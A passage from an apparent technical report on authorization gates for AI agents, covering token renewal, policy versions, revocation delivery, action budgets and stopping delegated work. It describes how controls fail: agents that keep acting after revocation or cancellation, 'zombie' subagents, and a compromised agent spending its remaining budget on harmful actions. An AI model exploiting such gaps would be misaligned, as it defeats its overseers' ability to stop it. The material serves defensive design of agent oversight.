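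What an agent starts with a token may continue after the token expires or is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may already have used the token to obtain another one or start a lasting job. If the bug-fix agent schedules a release for midnight using a token that expires at 2 p.m., the scheduler may run the release without checking the token again.

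A token can also expire too early. The deployment token in the bug-fix example lasted two hours, and the tests took longer. An all-day token would avoid the interruption, but it would also let the agent publish while it was still reading a stranger's bug report. It is safer to issue the deployment token after the tests, with a lifetime that covers only the release. If the token expires partway through a release to forty servers, some could be left with the old version and some with the new one, so the gate should check before the first update that enough time remains.

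### Renewal is a new decision

Software often renews access automatically by exchanging a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential, for new access tokens. A successful renewal may show only that the refresh token still works. If the maintainer withdrew permission to publish at 12:30, an automatic renewal at 1:00 could still give the agent a new publishing token.

A gate should therefore repeat the other four checks before it allows a renewal: origin, taint, policy and revocation. In the notation of Zhang and Zhang's framework, the renewed permissions should satisfy

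$$S_{\text{new}} \subseteq S_{\text{old}} \cap P_t,$$

where $S_{\text{old}}$ is what the old token allowed and $P_t$ is the agent's active authority now. Anything that the system has removed from $P_t$ stays removed. If the next phase needs a permission that the old token lacked, the agent has to make a new request under the original grant. Most renewals could still happen without a person, because programs can run these checks and involve someone only when one of them doesn't pass.

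Two existing designs help enforce this rule. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will typically not issue a refresh token, so an agent with a short-lived exchanged token has to request another when it expires. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a protocol for software teams that include agents, deliberately leaves tokens out of saved sessions, so an agent resuming work after a pause has no token to reuse, and the checks have to run again against the current state.

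### When the gate can't establish validity

An unrecognised signing key may mean that the token is forged, or that the issuer recently changed its keys and the gate's list is out of date. The gate should fetch the current list. If the key isn't on it, the token fails. If the gate can't fetch the list, the token's validity is unknown.

Clocks can also disagree, so a DPoP proof may appear to come from the future if the agent's clock is fast. Fett and colleagues let services tolerate a difference of seconds or minutes, or avoid relying on the agent's clock by supplying a value that contains the service's time. Neither method resolves a difference between the service's clock and the token issuer's, so a token close to its expiry may be valid by one clock and expired by the other.

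If the issuer is unreachable, a gate that already has its public key can still check the signature and the expiry date. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording a person's delegation to agents, makes all verification work offline, which suits isolated networks and unreliable connections. But an offline check can't detect a recent withdrawal. Subramanian and Sengupta consider withdrawal extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens entirely offline. They think the delay an online check adds to each request is usually worth accepting.

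Blackburn and colleagues offer a compromise in which the issuer publishes signed snapshots of which credentials are still in force. A gate may rely on a stored snapshot if

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{snapshot}} \leq \min(L_{\text{risk}}, L_{\text{policy}}),$$

where the two limits are the greatest age allowed for that level of risk and by the organization's policy. A routine payment to a known recipient can use a stored snapshot, while an irreversible payment or one to a new recipient needs a live answer. By the same reasoning, the bug-fix agent could use the test server on a ten-minute-old snapshot but would need a live check to publish.

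Short-lived tokens are another compromise. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of five minutes, after which the agent has to renew its token and any withdrawal of access takes effect. Railway's tokens for outside applications last an hour, and an application can keep using one it already holds until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn access. Even five minutes is a long time for an agent, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

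## Policy currency: whether the decision used the rules now in force

Suppose the security team introduces a rule at noon that requires a second reviewer before the bug-fix agent publishes. If the system reuses its nine o'clock decision or still holds the old rules, the agent will publish at one o'clock without that reviewer, even with a fresh token and a live grant.

### How old rules stay in use

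OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can queue commands for connected devices. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions before 2026.3.22 did not check queued commands against the current policy when delivering them. If an operator removed a command from the allowed list while it was waiting, the device could still run it. In the entry, the flaw has a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, partly because an attack would be difficult and do limited direct damage. According to the advisory text reproduced by the security company Corgea, OpenClaw fixed the flaw by rechecking each queued command against the current list at delivery.

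Old rules can also persist in a cached decision or in a policy engine that hasn't received the latest update. Cloud services often copy their policies to many servers, and an update reaches some before others. Iskander, Trainor and colleagues point out in *Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions* that a single transaction may then encounter several versions of the same policy.

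### Comparing versions before the next phase

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer outside the agent, treats an authorization decision as a function of three inputs:

$$d = \text{Eval}(A, P, S),$$

where $A$ is the action, $P$ the active set of policies and $S$ the relevant state of the system. Identical inputs always give the same answer, but a change in any of them may give a different one. A gate can detect a change in $P$ in four steps:

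1. **Identify the policy.** A version number shows which of two policies is newer. A digest, a fingerprint computed from the text, shows whether two copies are identical. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) uses both, together with the issuer's signature, and rejects an update unless its version is newer than the active one.
2. **Record the version with the decision.** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes the rule version in every policy decision, along with the result and the justification.
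3. **Compare it with the authoritative version** before the next phase.
4. **Evaluate the action again if they differ.** The new rules may still allow it.

A field labelled "version" may not identify the rules in force. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, supports rule files whose `version` field identifies the file format, so someone could rewrite every rule without changing it. A digest would reveal the edit. The specification also requires a version on the separate policy objects that agent frameworks enforce, but it requires audit entries to include only the policy's name, not its version. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell which version allowed an action.

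When several servers take part, Iskander and colleagues have a coordinator ask each one for its answer and the version it used. If every server used the newest version, the coordinator accepts the answers, and a single "no" aborts the transaction. Otherwise, it tells the outdated servers to update and evaluate again. They define two levels of agreement:

$$\text{View consistency: } \operatorname{ver}(P_i)=\operatorname{ver}(P_j) \text{ for all } i,j$$

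$$\text{Global consistency: } \operatorname{ver}(P_i)=\operatorname{ver}(P) \text{ for all } i$$

Here $P_i$ is the policy on server $i$, and $\operatorname{ver}(P)$ is the latest version anywhere. Servers that all use the same outdated policy can still satisfy view consistency. Global consistency requires a master copy for comparison, and rechecking it every round could in theory continue forever if the policy kept changing.

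In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured what version checks prevent and what drawbacks they have. They ran 240 tests per approach, and in 120 of them the current policy allowed the action the task required.

| Approach | Actions that broke the current policy | Allowed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the policy before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
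| Reread the policy, then apply a version gate | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the rules prevented most of the violations. The gate stopped the one that remained, but it also blocked 37 allowed actions because it required a valid record tying each action to the current version of the rules and to the steps that led to it. In a separate experiment, records of earlier steps were complete in every case when the surrounding software kept them, compared with 69% of cases without that software. Software should therefore attach the version to each action, so that the gate doesn't depend on a model copying it correctly.

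Another test started from outdated proposals. The gate blocked them all, and the agents then received a message about the mismatch and had one chance to correct their proposals. None of the 120 allowed actions went through, while agents that reread the policy before planning completed all 120. This suggests that an agent should plan the step again from the current rules after a mismatch, although more than one attempt at correction might have helped.

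### The new enemy problem

A system can also apply permission changes in the wrong order. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes how Google handles this in the system of the same name, which checks permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. The system stores access control lists, which record who may do what with an object.

Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the new material. Pang and colleagues call this the *new enemy* problem. It can also involve two permission changes, as when Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. A system that applies the second change but misses the first will show Bob the documents. The risk is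 the same if an agent does Charlie's part.

Checking the latest data every time would prevent the problem, but it would require slow synchronization between data centres around the world. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token called a *zookie*:

1. Before saving new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether the user may change the document. Zanzibar answers this request from its latest data.
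2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a zookie that encodes the time of the check. The application saves it together with the new content.
3. When someone later asks to read the content, the application sends the zookie, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent.

The check must use data at least as recent as the content, so $T_{\text{check}} \geq T_{\text{content}}$. Bob's removal has an earlier timestamp than the new material, so any check recent enough for the material also includes the removal. Within that limit, Zanzibar can use slightly old data from a nearby server. In one week of December 2018, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with fresher ones by about a hundred to one, and nearby servers could answer most of them.

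A zookie, Zanzibar's consistency token, sets only a minimum for how recent the data must be. If the bug-fix package carried a token from eleven o'clock, a check at one o'clock could use permissions from half past eleven and miss a change at noon. Zanzibar's usual delay is much shorter, but the token alone doesn't guarantee a short delay. Before publishing, a gate needs to check the latest permissions, as Zanzibar does for content changes.

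Zanzibar stores its access lists separately from the rules for interpreting them, such as a rule that anyone who can edit a document can also read it. It chooses one timestamp for each request, and every server in the cluster working on that request uses the rules as of that time. This prevents one answer from mixing two versions of the rules.

### Which version should govern a task already under way

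Knowing that the rules have changed doesn't settle which version should apply to work that has already started. Suppose the nine o'clock rules accept one maintainer's approval and limit the first hour of a release to five servers. At noon, the security team requires a second reviewer for login code, and the operations team allows releases to all forty servers at once. The bug-fix agent is ready to publish at one o'clock:

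| Approach | Second reviewer | Servers in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the newest rules | Required | Up to 40 |
| Keep the rules from the start of the task | Not required | Up to 5 |
| Apply tightenings at once, but loosenings only to new tasks | Required | Up to 5 |

**Always using the newest rules** is simple, and every task follows the same policy. *Sintr* (2026), a database design, takes this approach and aborts a transaction if someone commits a newer version of a relevant policy between the transaction's read and its commit. But loosening a rule immediately gives running agents more freedom than anyone considered when approving their tasks. In the example, a bad fix could reach all forty servers at once, although the maintainer approved the release when only five would receive it in the first hour.

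**Keeping the starting rules** makes a task predictable and its decisions easy to reproduce. This suits rules for calculations, such as which exchange rate to use in an expense report, where a change halfway through would make the result inconsistent. It is dangerous for safety rules, because a security team often tightens them in response to a problem that running tasks could make worse.

The best default is to make an agent's permissions easier to tighten than to loosen when policy changes. This extends the principle behind Zhang and Zhang's monitor, which treats changes in authority the same way. Zhang and Zhang note that Progent, a system for controlling agents' tool calls, narrows a policy automatically but asks for approval before expanding it.

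A gate can implement this approach by requiring both sets of rules to allow the action:

$$a \in R_{\text{start}} \cap R_{\text{now}},$$

where $R_{\text{start}}$ and $R_{\text{now}}$ are the sets of actions allowed at the start of the task and now. If the security team later withdraws the second-reviewer rule as a mistake, the original permission returns without a new task.

Testing the action against both versions also avoids classifying each edit as a tightening or a loosening. Many edits are both, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats such versions as incomparable. Microsoft's specification defines when one policy is stricter than another, but its definition counts blocked patterns without comparing them and ignores the list of allowed tools. A policy that allowed more tools could therefore count as stricter if it also lowered the limit on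 tokens, the units of text a model processes.

The main objection is that loosening a rule may correct a mistake. If a typing error in the nine o'clock rules blocked every release, the agent would remain blocked after someone fixed the error. A person would have to authorize a new task under the corrected rules, which takes time but gives the agent no unreviewed permission.

### Facts the rules depend on

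A decision can become outdated even if the policy text doesn't change. For example, a rule may let senior engineers publish, but the engineer who requested the release changes teams during the test run. Or a rule may let an agent email internal files, but someone reclassifies one of them as confidential. In Faramesh's notation, $S$ has changed but $P$ has not, so comparing policy versions won't reveal the problem.

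The paper on assurance-conditioned authorization gives an example from trading. An agent gets authorization for an order under version 41 of its authority, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which moves its authority to version 42. The enforcement point rejects the queued order and requires a full new authorization, even though nobody has edited the policy. The design can also track a separate version for the conditions behind a particular action, because these may change without affecting the agent's overall authority.

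The actions that rules control can change the facts the rules depend on. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a team that has spent nine credits of a ten-credit budget. The system checks two one-credit operations at the same moment. Each check counts nine credits spent and allows the operation, so spending reaches eleven. The team can also overspend when a person takes an hour to approve a request and other operations use up the budget in the meantime. If another operation can spend the credit between the check and the payment, rereading the budget before each operation isn't enough. The system has to reserve the credit or check the budget as part of the payment.

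*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the approval record with the current case just before the agent acts. The comparison can cover business facts, rules and approvals, any of which may have changed over several days. To make this possible, the record has to contain more than the word "approved". It also needs the facts that mattered to the approval, such as the requester's role and the file's classification, with the version of each.

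A gate that checks the latest records cannot detect a change that nobody has recorded. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a dismissed employee whose status the company hasn't yet updated. The gate would still treat that person as an employee.

### When the gate can't reach the policy store

Krishnan and colleagues consider it impractical to eliminate outdated facts, so they define when a system may safely use them. Under *weak stale-safety*, a system may grant a request only if it can verify that the action was authorized at some point in the recent past. *Strong stale-safety* requires the system to verify that the action was authorized after the request arrived and before the action took place.

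The paper's example is a group whose members can read shared documents offline. Each member's computer refreshes its copy of the permissions from time to time. The weaker condition lets a member open a document that was readable at the last refresh, but not one added since then. The group may have removed the member before the newer document existed, which is the new enemy problem in a disconnected system.

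As with stored credential snapshots, the last known rules may be enough for a few minutes of isolated tests, but publishing should meet the stronger condition and wait until the gate can reach the policy store. Krishnan and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of uses between refreshes, which works on a machine without a trustworthy clock. With a limit of three, for example, an agent could run only three tests under old rules, however long the outage lasted. A time limit is still useful because the agent might otherwise make its last permitted run a week later.

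Santos-Grueiro's design sets an exact limit on how old the facts behind an approval can be when one service approves an action and another carries it out. The approving service issues a single-use reservation that names the policy version and the exact effect. If the reservation lasts $\tau$ seconds and each clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the correct time, the facts can be at most $\tau + 2\epsilon$ seconds old when the other service uses the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the limit is 32 seconds. Santos-Grueiro proves this only for a fixed policy, so the result doesn't establish how quickly a new rule takes effect.

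An update can also be slow to take effect even when the policy store is working. Under the design in *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points*, the old version stays in force until more than half of the nodes that manage the policy report the new one, which means three nodes out of five. This keeps the nodes consistent, but a gate that has already been notified of a stricter version could hold the affected actions until that version takes effect.

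Existing systems differ in how they handle an unreachable store. Zanzibar's servers keep answering requests with rules they have already loaded, which suits a service whose users need constant access to their files. Microsoft's specification requires the policy engine to deny an action after any unhandled error, including a failure to reach an outside policy service. But if no local rule applies and every outside service returns an error, the engine uses the default action, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it. An operator who wants the gate to fail closed has to change that default to "deny".

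## Revocation status: whether withdrawn authority has stopped working

The maintainer's withdrawal at half past twelve stops the bug-fix release only once the components that could publish the fix have received the withdrawal and acted on it.

Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger a revocation even if no one has changed their mind, including the end of the task, a change of model or instructions, a leaked credential, poisoned memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. They also separate revocation from deletion by giving each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A suspended agent can't act, but auditors can still examine its records.

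### How a withdrawal reaches the gate

The most direct method is to ask the issuer before every action. The answer is current, but each action has to wait for it, and an outage at the issuer can stop the agent. Delegation adds to the wait. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that if any branch of a delegation tree can be revoked, the delay depends on the tree's depth.

A gate can instead *poll*, fetching a list or log of revocations at fixed intervals. This takes fewer requests, but the gate's copy can be out of date by up to one interval.

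With *push* delivery, the issuer sends a notice as soon as something changes. The main standards for this are the Shared Signals Framework (SSF) and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, published the final versions in September 2025 (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). SSF lets a sender and a receiver agree on which events to exchange, about whom and by what method, while CAEP defines the events.

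*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines three events that matter most here. "Session revoked" ends a login session. "Credential change" covers creating, changing or withdrawing a password, certificate or similar credential. "Token claims change" reports that a fact stated in a token, such as the holder's role, has changed, so it can also help a gate apply its policies to current facts.

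A CAEP notice can include the time of the revocation, which may be earlier than the notice itself. In the specification's first example, the gap is 168 seconds. A service can use the earlier time to look for actions it should not have allowed. CAEP has no event that describes one agent's delegation to another, so a company must itself connect a revoked session to the agent's grants. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange CAEP events, including revoked sessions and changed credentials.

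Short-lived credentials expire without a revocation notice, and heartbeats apply the same idea to subagents. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a design in which a subagent's credential works only while its parent keeps producing heartbeats, which are signed proofs that the parent is running. A service can check the latest proof with a stored public key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. The design targets "zombie agents", which keep working for minutes or hours after an operator shuts down their parent. But a heartbeat doesn't show that the maintainer still wants the release. If the parent is still running when the permission ends, some other mechanism has to stop its heartbeats.

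The last method is a budget, which makes a credential valid for a fixed number of actions. When the agent has used them up, it has to ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses if someone has withdrawn the permission.

### How many actions fit into the delay

The exposure is the number of actions an agent can still perform after a revocation. If the agent performs $v$ actions per second and the withdrawal takes at most $D$ seconds to reach the enforcement point, then

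$$N_{\text{exposed}} \leq v \times D.$$

The table applies this to an agent that performs ten actions per second, with illustrative settings for each method.

| Method | Longest delay | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer each time | The moment between the answer and the action | Those already past the check |
| Push, delivered in one second | 1 second, or no limit if the notice is lost | 10, or no limit |
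| Poll every five seconds | About 5 seconds | 50 |
| Heartbeat valid for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |
| Token valid for five minutes | 300 seconds | 3,000 |
| Budget of 50 actions | No time limit | 50 |

Revocation delays that were acceptable for people are dangerous for agents because agents act faster. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay allows 60 actions at one request per second, roughly a human pace, and 600,000 at 10,000 requests per second.

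$D$ can exceed a token's lifetime because an agent may renew its token just before the renewal service receives the withdrawal. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) therefore suggests allowing for $v(\text{TTL} + \delta)$ actions, where TTL is the token's lifetime and $\delta$ is the time the withdrawal takes to spread.

The harm depends on what each action does as well as how many actions the agent can take after the withdrawal. If the bug-fix agent updates one of the forty servers every two seconds, five-second polling would let it update at most three more after the withdrawal, while a five-minute token would let it finish all forty. But if a single request publishes the fix to every server, that one action does all the harm, and only a check immediately before it is quick enough.

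*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten revocation arrangements in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the components that allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. A fault kept the operator's notices from a fifth of the gateways, so simple push delivery informed only 80% of them. Asking the issuer each time took 600 messages per gateway, and refusing calls whenever the issuer didn't answer blocked 20% of legitimate work.

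Only two approaches met all the researchers' requirements, which covered reliability, overhead and evidence for auditors. One polled a signed log every ten seconds and let through about 50.5 outdated calls per gateway. The other combined push delivery with an independent way to recover missed notices, and let through 0.9 per gateway. When the fault affected half of the gateways, the second approach needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the researchers' limit of 8.1. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so it is better evidence for having a recovery route than for any exact figure.

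### A broker that polls every five seconds

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, measured these delays in a working prototype. The broker is a program outside the agent that makes approved changes to cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credentials to make them itself. Each approval is a signed certificate that includes a *revocation epoch*, the value of a shared counter when the approval was given. To revoke outstanding certificates, an operator advances the counter, and the broker then refuses any certificate with the old value.

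A single counter is easy to check, but it can't withdraw just one approval. If an operator advanced it to stop the bug-fix release, all other unused certificates would fail too, and the agents holding them would need new approvals.

The broker fetched the current value every five seconds. After an operator advanced the counter, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting every request with an old certificate. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected when revocations happen at random moments between polls.

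He and Yu also measured how much time the broker added to updating a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and to changing a firewall rule on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Component | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the target has changed since approval | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Create a short-lived credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
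| Reserve the certificate's single-use number | 3.2 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Write the outcome to the log | 0.55 ms | 1.42 ms |
| Verify the certificate | 0.25 ms | 0.28 ms |
| **Total** | **28.2 ms** | **136.9 ms** |

The revocation check adds little to these totals. Reading the stored counter took 0.03 ms, and a check without a stored value took 2.4 ms. In this deployment, fetching the current value before every change would have added about 2.4 ms and removed most of the five-second window. Polling mainly reduces the load on the revocation service. However, the prototype ran inside one private network, and a distant issuer would take longer to respond.

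The 5.2-second limit applies only to new requests. A credential the broker has already created lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest period AWS allows. The broker restricts each credential to the approved action and resource, but revocation doesn't shorten the credential's life, so that action could remain possible on AWS for up to fifteen minutes after authority is withdrawn.

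### Limiting the number of actions

Parakhin ran simulations in March 2026 to compare time limits with budgets, using abstract time steps called ticks. In the first scenario, a sales agent performed 100 operations per tick. In the second, ten slower agents formed a chain of delegation at a bank. In the third, an agent suddenly sped up, and a monitor automatically revoked its access. The table shows the average number of operations after revocation.

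| Method | Sales agent | Bank | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every agent and wait for replies | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry time | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Budget | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales figures, including the 120-fold improvement, follow directly from the chosen settings. A 60-tick lifetime at 100 operations per tick allows 6,000 operations, while a budget of 50 allows 50. A lifetime of half a tick would have done as well as the budget. More generally, doubling the agent's speed doubles the exposure under a time limit but doesn't change it under a budget.

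Budgets lost this advantage in the bank scenario, where agents worked slowly and took a long time to use up their 60 operations. The expiry time allowed slightly fewer unauthorized operations than the budget did, and notifying every agent allowed fewer than half as many. The budget's results also varied most from run to run, with a standard deviation of 13. An idle agent with a partly used budget could keep its credential indefinitely, so a gate should set both a budget and an expiry time.

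A budget of $n$ requires one renewal for every $n$ operations, so renewals equal 2% of operations for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten subagents with 50 operations each could perform 500 in total. Parakhin also warns that a compromised agent could spend its remaining operations on the most harmful ones available. A budget of 50 may suit reading files, but permission to publish should cover only one release.

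Neither kind of limit removes information the agent already has. If the agent has read 50 customer records, they remain in its context after its access ends.

### When a revocation is complete

A pushed revocation notice can arrive without taking effect. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, defines a standard in which the receiver's response indicates only whether the transmission succeeded. According to an IETF draft of the standard, the sender no longer needs to keep the notice after a success response. The receiver may still have to pass the notice on to the gateways that enforce it.

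Liu, Yu and Zhang divide this path into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a lasting queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every assigned gateway has started refusing the withdrawn permission and has confirmed this |
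| C5 | No action under that permission took effect during a stated period afterwards |

Stages C1 to C3 show progress but don't count as completion. For a delegation $e$, a set of gateways $G(e)$ and an observation period $W$, the revocation is complete if

$$C0(e) \land \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big(C4(g,e) \land C5(g,e,W)\big).$$

Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that a monitor can't use the first four stages alone to determine whether a revocation is complete. The issuer, sender and receiver can produce identical records in two different cases. In the first, every gateway receives the update and refuses the agent's calls. In the second, the receiver fails to reach one gateway, which still has the old permission and lets a call through. A monitor that has only the records up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases, and either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of them. The monitor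 needs evidence from the gateways and the effects, or a guarantee that gateways refuse calls when they lose contact with the receiver.

The researchers then created the second case on 16 machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A firewall rule stopped one receiver from contacting its gateways but left every other connection working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation.

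After the revocation, a test program made 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. The gateways with a working connection refused all 113 of their calls. The other four allowed all 112 of theirs, and every one took effect. The result was the same in 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The gateways refused every call when delivery was normal or once the researchers removed the firewall rule. The 49.8% failure rate comes from how the researchers assigned the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen in practice.

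In another test, an agent using GPT-4.1 mini chose its own tool calls. It attempted ten file and database tasks from the MCPMark benchmark, twice under each condition. The test program revoked the agent's access after its first tool call.

| How far the revocation got | Later calls | Calls allowed | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gateways enforced it | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| The receiver stored it, but not all gateways enforced it | 344 | 344 | 145 |

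The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, partly because it soon gave up. Only 4 of the experiment's 60 task runs met the benchmark's standard for success, so the test shows what an agent may change after a failed revocation but provides little evidence about agents that do their tasks well.

A second channel doesn't automatically fix this fault. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman and colleagues, lets receivers fetch notices themselves, and this worked in the researchers' tests. But once a receiver had acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak recorded it as delivered, so polling could not recover it. Recovery has to start from a missing confirmation at the gateway or read from a separate record. SSF also provides ways to check that a stream of notices works, but a test that ends at the receiver would not reveal a broken connection beyond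 it.

The researchers built a monitor that classifies a revocation as complete, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. "Complete" covers only the gateways, calls and period named beforehand. If an action gets through after revocation, the status remains "violated" even if the missing confirmation arrives later. The researchers tested the monitor on eight cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that treated storage by the receiver as completion wrongly reported the other seven as complete. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway was wrong five times, and the monitor was never wrong. The researchers designed both the cases and the monitor, so the results confirm the monitor's logic but don't show how well it would perform elsewhere.

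The absence of a revocation notice is weak evidence that nothing has been revoked, because a gateway that has lost its connection would have the same records. Before the bug-fix agent publishes, the gate should require a recent confirmation that the grant is still in force. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that high-impact workflows could pause new calls until the confirmations arrive, check each call with the issuer, or end the affected branches of the task.

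### Work that continues without the credential

Even when every gateway refuses the old credential, work that the agent started earlier may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, examines the signals that operators might mistake for a complete stop:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Subagents, queued messages and prepared actions may finish |
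| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks and scheduled triggers may continue |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens obtained with it may work, and services may finish jobs they have accepted |
| One service reports no remaining work | That service has closed its own part | A message from another service may be on its way |

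Common agent software gives few guarantees that work will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several systems. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Agent2Agent requires only an attempt to cancel and has no command to cancel all tasks, so an operator has to find and cancel each one. Microsoft's AutoGen cancels some running tools but lets others finish, and it also finishes processing the current message. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps.

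Training an agent to accept interruption doesn't ensure that withdrawn authority stops working. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that even if one agent stops willingly, another agent on the same job can still act unless the surrounding software blocks it. The paper proposes a gate between agents and their tools that can hold an action while a person decides, release it exactly once, refuse attempts to repeat it, and block further actions from a cancelled run.

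### Closing every path from one grant

Zhu and Wang extend this kind of blocking to work spread across several services. They define *root-scoped quiescence* as the state in which one withdrawn grant, the *root*, can no longer cause any new protected effect. Other work can continue under other grants. Reaching this state takes four steps:

1. **Retire the grant.** The issuer's ledger marks the current version of the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue, delegate or enlarge authority. Zhu and Wang call this the *cut*.
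2. **Fence every sink.** Each sink starts rejecting actions that depend on the retired version.
3. **Account for existing work.** Every task, token, trigger and reservation created under the grant has to end, lose its ability to cause further effects or move to another valid grant.
4. **Match the messages.** Each message sent between services under the old grant has to have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.

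The cut and the fences can't all happen at the same instant, because the services run separately. A sink may accept an action after the cut but before its own fence. Zhu and Wang allow this if the sink records the action and proves that it came before the fence. For an accepted action $k$ and a fence $b_p$ at sink $p$, the requirement is

$$k \prec_p b_p,$$

where $\prec_p$ means "earlier in that sink's own log". Using each sink's log avoids comparing clocks on different machines.

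Matching sent messages with received ones matters because services' separate reports can all be correct when made and still miss unfinished work. One service may report that it has nothing left to send, then send a final message. Another may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives.

If the bug-fix agent had scheduled the release before the maintainer withdrew permission, blocking the agent from obtaining new authority would not stop the scheduled job. Only the check at the deployment server would reject it.

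Zhu and Wang tested this difference in a local simulation, in which a worker had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began.

| Response | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. These were among 17 test cases, all of which gave the expected result. A separate checker rejected 44 falsified records. The tests support the protocol's logic, but they included no outside services, so they don't show how many real services could follow it.

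The protocol returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Not quiescent" means it has found work that could still cause an effect, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. If a service offers no way to inspect or fence its remaining work, the result stays indeterminate however long the operator waits. Quiescence doesn't undo earlier effects, so if the release went out before the fence, the maintainer has to reverse it separately.

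### When an agent has a second source of authority

Agents often work for more than one principal. Suppose the coding agent and a security team's scanning agent both delegate work to the same testing agent. If the coding agent's delegation is withdrawn, stopping the testing agent altogether would interrupt the security team's work.

*VERA* gives a rule for such cases. It treats agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows between them, starting from trusted roots. Withdrawing a delegation $e$ from graph $G$ should remove authority from the agents in

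$$T(e,G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

where $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that can be reached from a root. These are the agents whose every path back to a root used the withdrawn delegation. The testing agent still has a path through the scanning agent, so it keeps its authority.

Simpler rules revoke too much or too little. Revoking the receiving agent and everything below it would stop the testing agent unnecessarily, while revoking only agents within one organization could miss a contractor's agent whose only authority came through the withdrawn delegation.

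Liu, Yu and Jiang compared the rules on 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for coordinating agents. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid source of authority. VERA let the agent continue in all 320, but revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. Revoking only within one organization left authority in place in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have taken effect across an organizational boundary. VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because its own rule defined the correct answer. The comparison is more useful for showing how the other rules fail, but the researchers designed the workflows, so the rates may differ in real use.

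When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effects have to be calculated together. The testing agent has authority from both the coding agent and the scanning agent, so it keeps some authority if only one delegation ends but has none if both do. Calculating each withdrawal separately would miss that loss. In randomly generated graphs, combining separate calculations missed at least one such agent in about 21% of the sampled groups of withdrawals. This matters most in an emergency, when a security team may revoke many delegations at once.

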